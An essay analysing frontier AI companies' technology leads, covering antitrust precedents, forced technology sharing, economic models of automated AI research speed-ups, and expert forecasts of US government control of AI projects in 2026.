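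Of these measures, only the waiting period directly targets an automated research lead, because it would delay the use of each new model for research. An equal wait for every developer would give officials more time to react, but it would not shorten the lead in months.

Foreign developers would be the main problem. Three waits of 75 days total about seven and a half months, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. If American developers made no progress during the waits and Chinese developers kept their pace, the gap would close after three generations of models. It would probably close more slowly, because American developers could use the time for other work and Chinese developers learn partly from American releases. The calculation still shows why the employees asked for an international effort.

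According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use regulation to protect themselves. The concern is reasonable, since large companies can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than small ones. But a rule limited to the most capable models would affect the leaders first and exempt most small developers. Its effect would depend largely on where Congress set the threshold and whether it adjusted it as cheaper models became more capable.

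### Antitrust law and safety talks

Developers could try to slow down together without waiting for a law, but American antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint promise to delay better products could look like such an agreement, and the companies could not defend it simply by saying that the delay made everyone safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful.

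In a lawsuit on 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, citing their leaders' public support for a slowdown. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

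Both positions make sense for different kinds of cooperation. Companies can usually share research on how to detect a dangerous model without much legal risk, because it doesn't limit what any of them sells. Agreeing on when to train or release the next model carries much more legal risk. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most of them opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would reassure companies about government action, but private customers could still sue.

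The US Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. The government used this procedure during the Covid-19 pandemic so that companies could coordinate medical supplies. It could in principle cover a joint delay in AI training, but someone would have to show that the delay served national defence, which the Pentagon might dispute.

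An exemption would also carry a risk if one developer were far ahead. In talks about pacing, the leader would have the most to lose from a delay and the most information about what the next models could do. It might agree only to terms that kept its rivals behind. In 1920, the Navy pushed radio companies to share patents, and the agreements they reached similarly shut out other manufacturers.

### China and the European Union

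China has tried to keep its leading developers' know-how at home. DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. In March 2025 The Information reported that some of its employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that officials were helping to screen its potential investors. DeepSeek had published its model weights for anyone to use, so the restrictions could protect only what its researchers knew about building the next model.

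The European Union has mainly worried about competition. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Meta, which had changed WhatsApp's terms to exclude other companies' AI chatbots while keeping its own. In February 2026 the Commission told Meta it intended to order the company to readmit competitors while the case continued. Such interim orders partly address the long delays seen in the IBM and Google cases. But the complaint concerned access to WhatsApp's users rather than Meta's AI models, which were not the best available.

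The EU also supervises the developers of the most powerful models, wherever they are based, under its AI Act. The developer of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations must normally assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold is based on the amount of computing used, so developers above it have the same duties whether they are leaders or followers. Regulators could learn a good deal about a leader through these rules without reducing its lead.

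### Why governments start with the tools they already have

In most of these cases, officials first used something the company already wanted from them as leverage. Anthropic wanted military contracts, DeepSeek's staff needed permission to travel, and Intel needed its grants. Such leverage works quickly, as it did for Japan's trade ministry against IBM, though a judge may intervene later.

Hegseth could ban Anthropic partly because other developers sold models that could replace Claude. If a developer had a decisive technology lead, the same ban would deprive the military of the best technology while its adversaries tried to steal or copy it. The government would then have more reason to carry out Hegseth's other threat and compel the company to supply its technology.

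While government lawyers were defending the ban in court, White House officials were discussing cooperation with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the press reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it. Agencies seem to have found it hard to forgo a system they considered unusually useful. This is only one case, and the March injunction had already freed agencies to use Anthropic's products. But the case suggests that a larger lead would make a government both more dependent on the developer and more eager to control it.

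## Economic models of a technology lead and of forced sharing

A government that came to depend on one AI developer could order it to share its technology, as American authorities once made Bell and Xerox do. Other firms could then use what the leader had already built, but the leader would have less to gain from its next invention, and so would any firm that hoped to overtake it and expected the same treatment. Economists have models of this trade-off, and separate models of how fast research could go once AI does it.

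### What an inventor stands to gain

Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that market power can help innovation. A large firm can pay for research out of its profits, and it will take the risk if it expects to keep the gains for a while. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to invent than a newcomer, because some sales of its better product would replace sales it already makes.

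Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year, and an improved product would earn $130 million. The monopolist would gain only $30 million a year by inventing it, whereas a newcomer that took over the market would gain the full $130 million. If the research costs the equivalent of $50 million a year, only the newcomer will do it. AT&T's decision to shelve the answering machine fits this argument. But if anyone may copy the improved product as soon as it appears, competition drives the price down, the newcomer earns almost nothing, and nobody pays for the research. Arrow considered what a firm loses by inventing and Schumpeter what it can keep afterwards, so both can be right about the same industry. An order that covered future inventions would reduce the reward for research more than the Bell decree did, since Bell could still charge for later patents.

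The evidence does not clearly favour either economist. Acemoglu's *Competition, Policy and Technological Progress* (2016) notes that in standard models competition reduces innovation by cutting the innovator's expected profit, but that several studies of real firms are inconsistent with this. Microsoft's research spending had been rising relative to its sector's average since the mid-1980s, but appears to have fallen back after the Justice Department sued the company in May 1998. So did the spending of ten other large technology companies, which should have benefited from restraints on Microsoft. Acemoglu and Akcigit's *Intellectual Property Rights Policy, Competition and Innovation* (2012) points out that smaller firms may have raised the average by spending more, or that the cause may have been unrelated to the lawsuit.

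### Whether a larger lead should get more protection

Acemoglu and Akcigit concluded that governments should force sharing mainly on firms with small leads, because such firms also care about how the government will treat them once their leads are large. In 2001, the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues had suggested roughly the opposite, that sharing should be forced mainly on firms that are far ahead, which face the least competition.

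Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year with a small lead and $15 million with a large one, but nothing in a year when the government opens the firm's technology to rivals. The firm is deciding whether to do the research that would turn its small lead into a large one.

| Yearly chance that the government opens the technology | Expected profit, small lead | Expected profit, large lead | Reward for moving ahead |
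|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $15 million | $5 million |
| 50% for any lead | $5 million | $7.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 50% for small leads only | $5 million | $15 million | $10 million |
| 50% for large leads only | $10 million | $7.5 million | −$2.5 million |

If a government applies the same sharing rule to leads of every size, the reward for further research halves. If it forces sharing only when the lead is small, the reward doubles, because a firm that extends its lead both earns higher profits and escapes forced sharing. If it forces sharing only when the lead is large, the firm loses money by moving further ahead.

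Acemoglu and Akcigit built this logic into a model of a whole economy. Each industry has two firms making the same product, and each innovation by the leader makes its production 5% more efficient. The leader sets its price just low enough to keep the other firm out, so its profit depends on the gap between them. It keeps about 5% of revenue as profit when one step ahead and about 22% when five steps ahead. In the basic version, a follower that makes one successful invention catches up with the leader, however far behind it was. The government decides how soon followers may copy the leader for free.

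With patents that never expired, the model economy grew by 1.86% a year. Weakening protection equally for every leader did not help. The best policy let followers copy a one-step lead after about 1.4 years on average and a two-step lead after about 12 years, but never let them copy a lead of three steps or more. Fewer people worked in research under this policy, but growth rose to 2.04% a year because more of them worked where they added most to productivity. After 50 years, the faster growth would make the economy about 9% larger.

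In another version, followers normally catch up one step at a time but can draw level at once by paying a licence fee that the government sets. Charging the same fee for every lead cut growth from 2.5% to 2.1%. Growth returned to 2.5% when the fee for copying a five-step lead was more than twice the fee for a two-step lead, and consumers still benefited from lower prices. The leader loses more when a follower draws level than the follower gains, so the firms would not have agreed on these licences themselves, which gives the government a reason to require them.

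A government that acted only against a decisive technology lead would be following the policy in the last line of the table. The model counts against that policy if the goal is growth, but a government that wanted to stop any firm from getting so far ahead would be weakening the incentive on purpose.

Acemoglu and Akcigit measured success only by people's consumption, so their model leaves out military security, accidents and a firm's political power. They also write that they were not trying to derive practical policy. An even more important limitation for AI is that their basic model assumes being ahead does not make a leader's research any easier. The leader does less research as its lead grows, because each further step adds less to its profit. But a developer that leads in automated research could find each step easier than the last.

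### When better software does more research

Chan and colleagues describe AI progress with an equation that economists also use for research in other industries:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the amount of research labour. The number λ measures how much extra labour adds to progress, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β).

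The returns to research effort, r, equal λ divided by β. When the software becomes twice as good, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β, so growth speeds up when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1.

Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The averages across the three areas are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes r about 1.4. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. The table starts from that pace and shows how long later doublings would take if r were 1.4 or lower. The figures for r = 0.8 use λ = 0.8 and β = 1.

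| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 months |
| Fifth | 7.8 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Ninth | 13.6 months | 4.5 months | 0.5 months |
| All nine | 75 months | 41 months | 17 months |

With r at 1.4, progress would be more than ten times as fast after nine doublings, or about 17 months. Developers would then make as much progress in roughly five weeks as they now make in a year. The 17 months would start once AI can do all the research, which has not happened yet.

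### How firm the estimates are

The range of 1.2 to 1.9 covers only the central estimates. The 90% intervals for the three areas are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so r could be below 1 in two of them. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting authors on published papers, a count that may include too many people or too few.

The historical data also come from years when developers were rapidly adding computing power. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from more chips, in which case r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing so fast. But most estimates omit improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, so the true value of r could be higher. Economists have tested such equations on industries that grew by a few percent a year, not on anything that doubled in weeks.

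Even if r is above 1, a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress. Chan and colleagues report that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone appears impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. Large training runs can take three months or more, while the ninth doubling in the table takes about two weeks. To sustain that pace, developers would have to keep improving the same model or learn to train new ones much faster.

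Some tasks may also stay with people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic as AI wrote more code. If review takes a fifth of a project's time, the project can go at most five times faster, even if AI does everything else instantly.

The supply of researchers is less likely to be the limit. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a day. If one day of a researcher's work takes 500,000 tokens, that would equal the work of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate also assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's.

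### How much research AI does now

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for users. These estimates cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents.

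OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. But very little of their output was high-level planning, and OpenAI expected its overall progress to speed up less than the amount of agent work did.

Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The 26% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate for tasks of a certain length.

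Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. By late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Google may have changed quickly, or the two statements may refer to different kinds of work.

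Outsiders have examined Anthropic most closely. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying its internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

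### What a doubling of progress implies

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling research labour. AI capabilities depend on both software and the computing power used for training, so software alone would have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if it matters about as much as labour, labour would have to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times.

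Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough to double progress. Anthropic had suggested that this would take roughly ten times the productivity increase it was then seeing, which Redwood interprets as about a 40-fold increase.

The disagreement matters for the 17-month result. Chan and colleagues leave out limits on computing power, so in their calculation doubling research labour makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Under Cotra's assumption, the same doubling makes software progress only 1.4 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 0.5. If β stayed at 1.01, r would be about 0.5 and progress would fade. This does not prove that r is below 1, because an estimate that allowed for limited computing power would probably change β as well. Cotra still thinks AI could speed up researchers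 more and more as it improves.

### The size of today's lead

The lead among public models at the end of 2026 is small. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The previous record, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was 169, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead is a little over four months of progress.

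That lead lasted less than four months. On 17 November Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer model had roughly tied Anthropic's. A gap in months measures how long it would take to get from one model's score to the other's at the usual pace of progress, but a rival may catch up sooner if its next model is almost ready. Converting points to months also depends on the pace assumed. If the best score were now rising by 28 points a year, a five-point gap would equal only about two months.

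Released models may also not show the true lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that scores for public models can look like a single jump followed by ordinary progress, but that this interpretation no longer fits once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

A short lead could matter much more if research sped up, according to Chan and colleagues' equation. Suppose that two developers have the same computing power and follow the path for r = 1.4, but one is four months behind and can't copy the leader. At today's pace, the leader's software is 1.9 times as good as its rival's. When the leader finishes its ninth doubling, its software is about 23 times as good.

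This also limits what one act of forced sharing could achieve. If the government gave the rival a month-old copy of the leader's software, the leader's current version would be only 1.2 times as good as the copy at today's pace. By the ninth doubling, it would be 3.3 times as good. Keeping the two developers close would require almost continuous sharing, which is the kind most likely to reduce the reward for further research. But Chan and colleagues' equation contains no profits or rivals, so it can't show how much the leader would cut back on research. It also can't show whether software 23 times as good would bring military or commercial dominance.

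### Years in court against months of research

For each American lawsuit, the table gives the time from filing to the first remedy that took effect or, where later steps matter, to the decision that set the remedy.

| Case | Lawsuit | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, patents | January 1949 | Consent decree, January 1956 | 7.0 |
| AT&T, break-up | November 1974 | Settlement, January 1982; split, January 1984 | 7.1 to the settlement, 9.1 to the split |
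| IBM, punched-card machines | January 1952 | Consent decree, January 1956 | 4.0 |
| IBM, computers | January 1969 | No remedy; suit dropped, January 1982 | 13.0 |
| Microsoft | May 1998 | Settlement, November 2001 | 3.5 |
| Google, search | October 2020 | Remedy decision, September 2025 | 4.9 |
| Google, advertising | January 2023 | Remedy decision, September 2026 | 3.6 |

Even the quickest case took more than twice as long as the 1.5 years in which AI progress might become ten times as fast. Seventeen months after the government sued Microsoft, the judge had not yet issued his findings of fact. At the same point in the Google search case, the trial was still about a year and a half away. The table leaves out the investigations before each lawsuit and any appeals after the outcome.

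The two periods need not start together, because a government could sue before AI did all the research if the developer had already done something illegal. Chan and colleagues cite tentative projections that AI could do research projects lasting months by mid-2028. If full automation came then, the 17 months would end in late 2029. A lawsuit filed in December 2026 that moved as fast as the Microsoft case would produce a remedy in mid-2030.

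Officials may also disagree about when the 17 months began. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when AI makes overall progress twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much. The company told investors in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the removed evidence, thinks the company has already met it.

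Governments can act much faster without a lawsuit, as the Pentagon did when it cut off Anthropic within days. They could also slow the research. If all research stopped for Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before each of the nine doublings, the waits would add about 22 months, assuming 75 days each. The total would rise from 17 months to a little over three years, still slightly shorter than the Microsoft case.

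## Base rates and expert forecasts of government takeover

A government could build the decisive system itself or take over the leading project, instead of suing or restricting the developer. Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025), in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, asked six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy how likely this is in the United States. On average, they gave a 34% chance that the government would lead the project that builds the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. Only 7 of those 34 percentage points came from nationalising a company mid-project or legally compelling one to do the work.

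### What counted as a government project

Anderson-Samways and Delaney use the term AIR-10 for a system that makes research on algorithms and model designs ten times faster. The definition excludes the engineering of large training runs and the design of chips. In principle, researchers could test for AIR-10 by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI made after 2022 and other teams one week with the new system. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which teams had used the system.

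A project counted as government-led only if the government decided whether and when to start and stop developing the model, and acquired the finished model so that it could decide how to use it. A company could still do all the daily work and keep a copy of the model.

This is a strict test. The government would not count as leading a project if the president received daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it at any time, but never did, and the company alone got the model. It also would not count if a law only made the company hand over a copy at the end. The two powers together could be enough. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a power to block risky training runs, which would meet at most the first half of the test.

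The 34% forecast is also conditional on AIR-10 first appearing in the United States by the end of 2035, so the overall chance of a successful government project by then is lower. If AIR-10 had a 60% chance of meeting that condition, for example, the overall chance would be about 20%.

### How the panel reached its numbers

Anderson-Samways and Delaney listed 82 candidates, partly from their own professional networks, and invited 26 of them. The 11 who accepted included people who had worked for the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and two large AI companies.

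The participants met online for three hours and followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). In the Delphi method, experts make estimates, read one another's reasons and revise; IDEA is a version that does not push them to agree. After some forecasting training, each participant privately entered a probability, a 90% interval and reasons. The interval was the range in which they thought an ideal forecaster with all the available information would put the probability. They then saw the other entries under pseudonyms, studied data on past American innovations, discussed their disagreements and gave final estimates, which Anderson-Samways and Delaney averaged.

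| How the government would lead | Chance | A reason for | A reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium of two or more laboratories | 14% | It need not pick a winner among the companies | Rivals may work together badly |
| Voluntary contract with one company | 9% | The company gets money for work it already wants to do | Congress may be slow to pay |
| Government laboratory | 4% | The government could ban the research elsewhere and hire the staff | Its laboratories are far behind in talent and computing power |
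| Nationalisation in mid-project | 4% | A sudden disaster could call for quick action | Staff might resign in protest |
| Legal compulsion of one company | 3% | An adversary's breakthrough could call for a quick response | Companies already want to build the system |

The forecasters' average estimate was 28%, and the policy experts' was 40%. The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. Three participants thought that competition with China could push the government to lead. Four expected the government to leave the work to companies because it supports free markets or lacks expertise. Four thought the government would move too slowly if AIR-10 arrived within several years. If there was a government project, the panel estimated a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control it.

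The panel had only 11 members, so its result depended on who they were. If each group's average had stayed the same, a panel of ten experts and one forecaster would have produced 39%, while a panel of ten forecasters and one expert would have produced 29%. People who find a government project plausible may also have been more willing to spend three hours discussing one. A bigger panel might not have been much more accurate, though, since earlier research on this method found little improvement beyond six to 12 participants.

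Anderson-Samways and Delaney report that participants' estimates changed fairly little on average after discussion, although eight of the 11 raised theirs because of the historical data. First estimates accounted for 90% of the variation in final ones (an R² of 0.9), so the 34% is an average of views that stayed far apart. R² alone would not reveal a shift if everyone had moved by the same amount. Participants were also no more certain at the end, when their intervals averaged 50 points wide, compared with 49 at the start.

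### How the reference class changes the forecast

The historical data covered 35 American innovations in five reference classes. Anderson-Samways and Delaney checked whether each innovation came from a project that met their two-part definition.

| Reference class | Government-led | Why AIR-10 might belong in it |
|---|---|---|
| Past AI developments | 23% | It is the next step in the same field |
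| General-purpose technologies | 40% | Many industries would use it |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% | It could do both good and harm |
| Ambitious science and engineering | 63% | It is hard to build and may not pay off |
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of US GDP | 78% | It may need enormous spending |

A forecaster would start from 23% using only past AI and from 78% using only megaprojects. Giving past AI three times as much weight as megaprojects produces 0.75 × 23% + 0.25 × 78% = 37%, close to the panel's figure. Reversing the weights produces 64%. The simple average of all five classes is 52%.

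Participants could also use an interactive tool that estimated how much each feature, such as being dual-use, raised or lowered the chance of government leadership. With all five classes weighted equally, the tool put that chance at 59%, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. The panel's final forecast was well below that, so most participants seem to have thought that either AI or the government differs from the typical case.

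There are good reasons to discount the highest figure. Governments usually lead megaprojects because nobody else can afford them, but AI developers and their investors already pay for data centres on that scale. One participant pointed out that the US government has led fewer technology projects since the Cold War. However, the low figure for past AI comes mostly from systems that had little military importance when researchers built them.

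The classes are also small, so a single project can change the percentages noticeably. A share of 78% could mean seven projects out of nine, in which case one fewer government-led project would lower it to 67%. The lists also favour technologies that succeeded and became famous, so they may leave out government projects that failed.

A more serious problem is that the data show who led the work on each innovation, not what the government did once a private firm was ahead. One participant noted that the data contained no case of nationalisation. But even if each of 35 projects had an independent 8% chance of nationalisation, there would be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none. The record is therefore compatible with the panel's 4% and with a figure twice as high.

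### A national project or control without ownership

Some writers have been much more confident than the panel. In his 2024 essay *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He expected the leading American developers to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

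Aschenbrenner argued that only a government can protect such a system from Chinese spies, and that no democracy would leave a decisive weapon under a chief executive's command. He expected officials to act late and then suddenly, as they did when Covid-19 arrived. Work on the atomic bomb followed a similar course. Einstein warned President Roosevelt by letter in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for research, and the full-scale effort didn't begin until December 1941.

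Aschenbrenner's project could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin rather than nationalisation, so the panel would probably have counted it as a consortium or a contract. Aschenbrenner and the panel disagree mainly about probability. He called the project inevitable, while the panel gave all forms of government leadership together about one chance in three.

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued in *Soft Nationalization* (2024) that a single national project was unlikely. They expected the government to gain control gradually, through measures such as inspections, security rules for staff, limits on customers, control over computing power and perhaps shareholdings. They thought it would combine as many of these as its security concerns required and nationalise companies only as a last resort.

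They argue that even taking only the AI laboratories of Microsoft, Google and Meta would cause huge legal and financial disruption, because each company was worth more than $1 trillion and had built its plans around AI. They also argue that ownership would often add little. A government that wants to keep a model from China and use it for cyber defence can order both without running the company's consumer business.

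Two papers support parts of this argument. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a public-private partnership more likely than a state-run project, because the government would want companies' willing help and companies would want to keep making a profit. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a government project could use so much computing power that nobody else could train a leading model. The effect would be close to nationalisation, although no company would change hands.

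The argument about expense and legal trouble is weaker than the argument about ownership, because these problems matter a great deal to officials who regard AI as an important industry but much less to those who believe it will decide a war.

Users of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, seemed to expect less government involvement than the panel did, but the two groups may have disagreed less than their headline figures suggest. In early 2025, Metaculus users gave a 13% chance that a government project would develop the first "transformative AI". Their question, *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), covers the whole world and asks what kind of group will do the work, so users might credit a government contractor's system to the company. The panel's total falls from 34% to 22% without contracts and compulsion, and to 8% without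 the consortium as well.

### The predictions in December 2026

No project like the one Aschenbrenner described existed by December 2026, though the prediction has until 2028 to come true. The closest candidates have different aims. The Genesis Mission uses AI to speed up science. The official website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as a programme of 15 federal agencies, and *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that its budget of just over $5 billion is spread across 278 projects. President Trump's Super Intelligence Force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and others, but *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no budget or statutory authority.

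Cheng and Katzke's prediction fits events better. During 2026 the government threatened to compel Anthropic, banned it from military work and temporarily restricted access to one of its models, without buying any shares in the company. The Cairo Review describes a June order that set up a voluntary arrangement for officials to examine new models 30 days before release, and concludes that soft nationalisation is already under way. But the prediction is easy to satisfy, because almost any new rule or contract counts as another step. A harder test would come if officials became convinced that these measures were not enough.

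The panel's view of politics has held up less well. Three participants argued in 2025 that the political climate did not support nationalisation. By June 2026, Trump was open to partial government ownership of AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In August, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders called for outright nationalisation of OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them (2026, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*). However, these ideas are about sharing profits or rescuing a failing business, and neither requires the company to have a large lead. In September, the vice president still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

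Faster AI progress probably lowers the chance that the government will build AIR-10 first. Suppose a forecaster gives a government project a 10% chance if AIR-10 arrives by 2028 and a 45% chance if it arrives later. If the chance of arrival by 2028 is 30%, the overall forecast is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 45%, or about 35%. If that chance is 60%, the forecast drops to 24%. But rapid progress could also alarm officials sooner, which would raise the forecast.

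### If a company builds the system first

In the workshop, AIR-10 counted as privately developed if a company built it, even if the government seized it a week later. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire an existing system, and two said it was more likely to nationalise a company after seeing impressive results. If the government took control in a third of the cases where a company built AIR-10 first, the total chance of government control would be 34% + 66% ÷ 3 = 56%.

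Other forecasts cover government control at any stage. In November 2025, 82 Metaculus users answering *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) put the chance of control over some AI company or project before 2029 at 20%. On the betting market Kalshi, the odds of operational control before 2030 were 37% on 18 March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap, which republishes such prices. The later deadline explains some of the difference, and the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic a few weeks earlier may explain more. But the takeover of a minor company could settle either question, so these odds are weak evidence about the leading firm.

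Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) asks whether that group will be part of a government project. The forecast barely changed between October 2024 (10%) and July 2026 (11%), even though officials became far more involved with AI developers in that period.

None of these questions covers the likelihood of a takeover if one developer had a decisive technology lead. The Cairo Review lists four developments that could bring a takeover closer in the United States: a model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, officials learn of a major advance too late, the armed forces come to depend on private models, or China makes a breakthrough. An automated research lead could cause the first three together if it developed inside the company and no other developer could replace the leader.

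## Where the precedents fit an automated research lead and where they fail

Imagine an American company, Firm A, whose AI systems do most of its research. It is a year ahead of its closest rival. Among released models, only GPT-4 has led for about a year. Firm A uses its best system only inside the company and sells an older one, which is still as good as anything else on the market. It has few important patents. Its advantage rests on model weights, secret methods, a few hundred specialists and a very large number of chips. It has broken no law.

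A government that wanted to end Firm A's lead could split the company up, take control of it, or order it to share its technology. Governments developed all three tools for companies whose main assets were patents, factories and networks.

### What Firm A could share

The Bell and Xerox orders covered patents, which officials could list by number. A government could make Firm A share at least four things besides patents.

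| What Firm A shares | What a rival gets | How it compares with a patent licence |
|---|---|---|
| Paid access | Answers from a model that stays on Firm A's computers | Firm A can slow it down or limit it |
| Model weights | A working copy of the model as it is that day | Works at once, but nobody can take it back |
| Training methods | Code, data recipes and test results | The closest match, but secret until Firm A hands them over |
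| Research agents | AI workers that the rival can set to work on its own projects | No close match, because every agent needs chips |

Written training methods come closest to a patent, because any number of companies can use them at once. They also resemble the blueprints and formulas that Xerox had to hand over. But they may be hard to transfer. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former engineer at a leading AI laboratory, says that nobody has a fixed recipe for the best models. An improvement designed for one company's systems may not suit another's, and much of the most valuable knowledge exists only in people's heads.

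Access to research agents would do the most to close the gap, because it would give a rival the source of Firm A's lead and not just its latest result. But an order would have to specify how much of its computing power Firm A must give up to run the agents for the rival. If the rival ran them on its own chips, Firm A would have to hand over the weights.

### Why cheap access could backfire

When competitors pay for access to Firm A's model, Firm A still controls how well it works. Staff at the AI developer xAI used Anthropic's Claude to write software until Anthropic cut them off, according to reports that jhallard cites. A government could forbid such cutoffs, but a firm can also hurt competitors by giving them a worse model at the same price.

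*The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a firm that sells access to its AI model and a product of its own built on that model. The firm can give competitors slower answers, fewer features or tighter limits on how much text they can submit. It then wins some of their customers but loses access fees when competitors give up or go elsewhere. In the model, the incentive to degrade service grows as the firm's own product becomes more profitable, and shrinks as the access fee rises or as competitors find it easier to leave. Forced licensing usually lowers the fee, and a decisive technology lead leaves competitors without an equally good alternative, so both would strengthen that incentive.

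Suppose Firm A earns $20 a month from each user of its own coding tool and charges a competitor $12 a month for each user of a tool that runs on Firm A's model. If bad service drives a user from the competitor to Firm A, Firm A gains $8 a month. If a regulator cuts the fee to $4, the gain rises to $16, which gives Firm A more reason to degrade the competitor's service. Low royalties did not create this incentive for Bell or Xerox, because neither company could make a published patent work less well.

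Besanson would require firms to offer equal service and non-discriminatory terms, and to disclose why some customers get a better model than others. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 but limited a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. Besanson argues that an advantage based on access to a better model can last longer than one based on slow service, because competition between ordinary models does not reduce it. Besanson's analysis assumes a single supplier, which did not describe the market in 2026 but comes close to describing Firm A.

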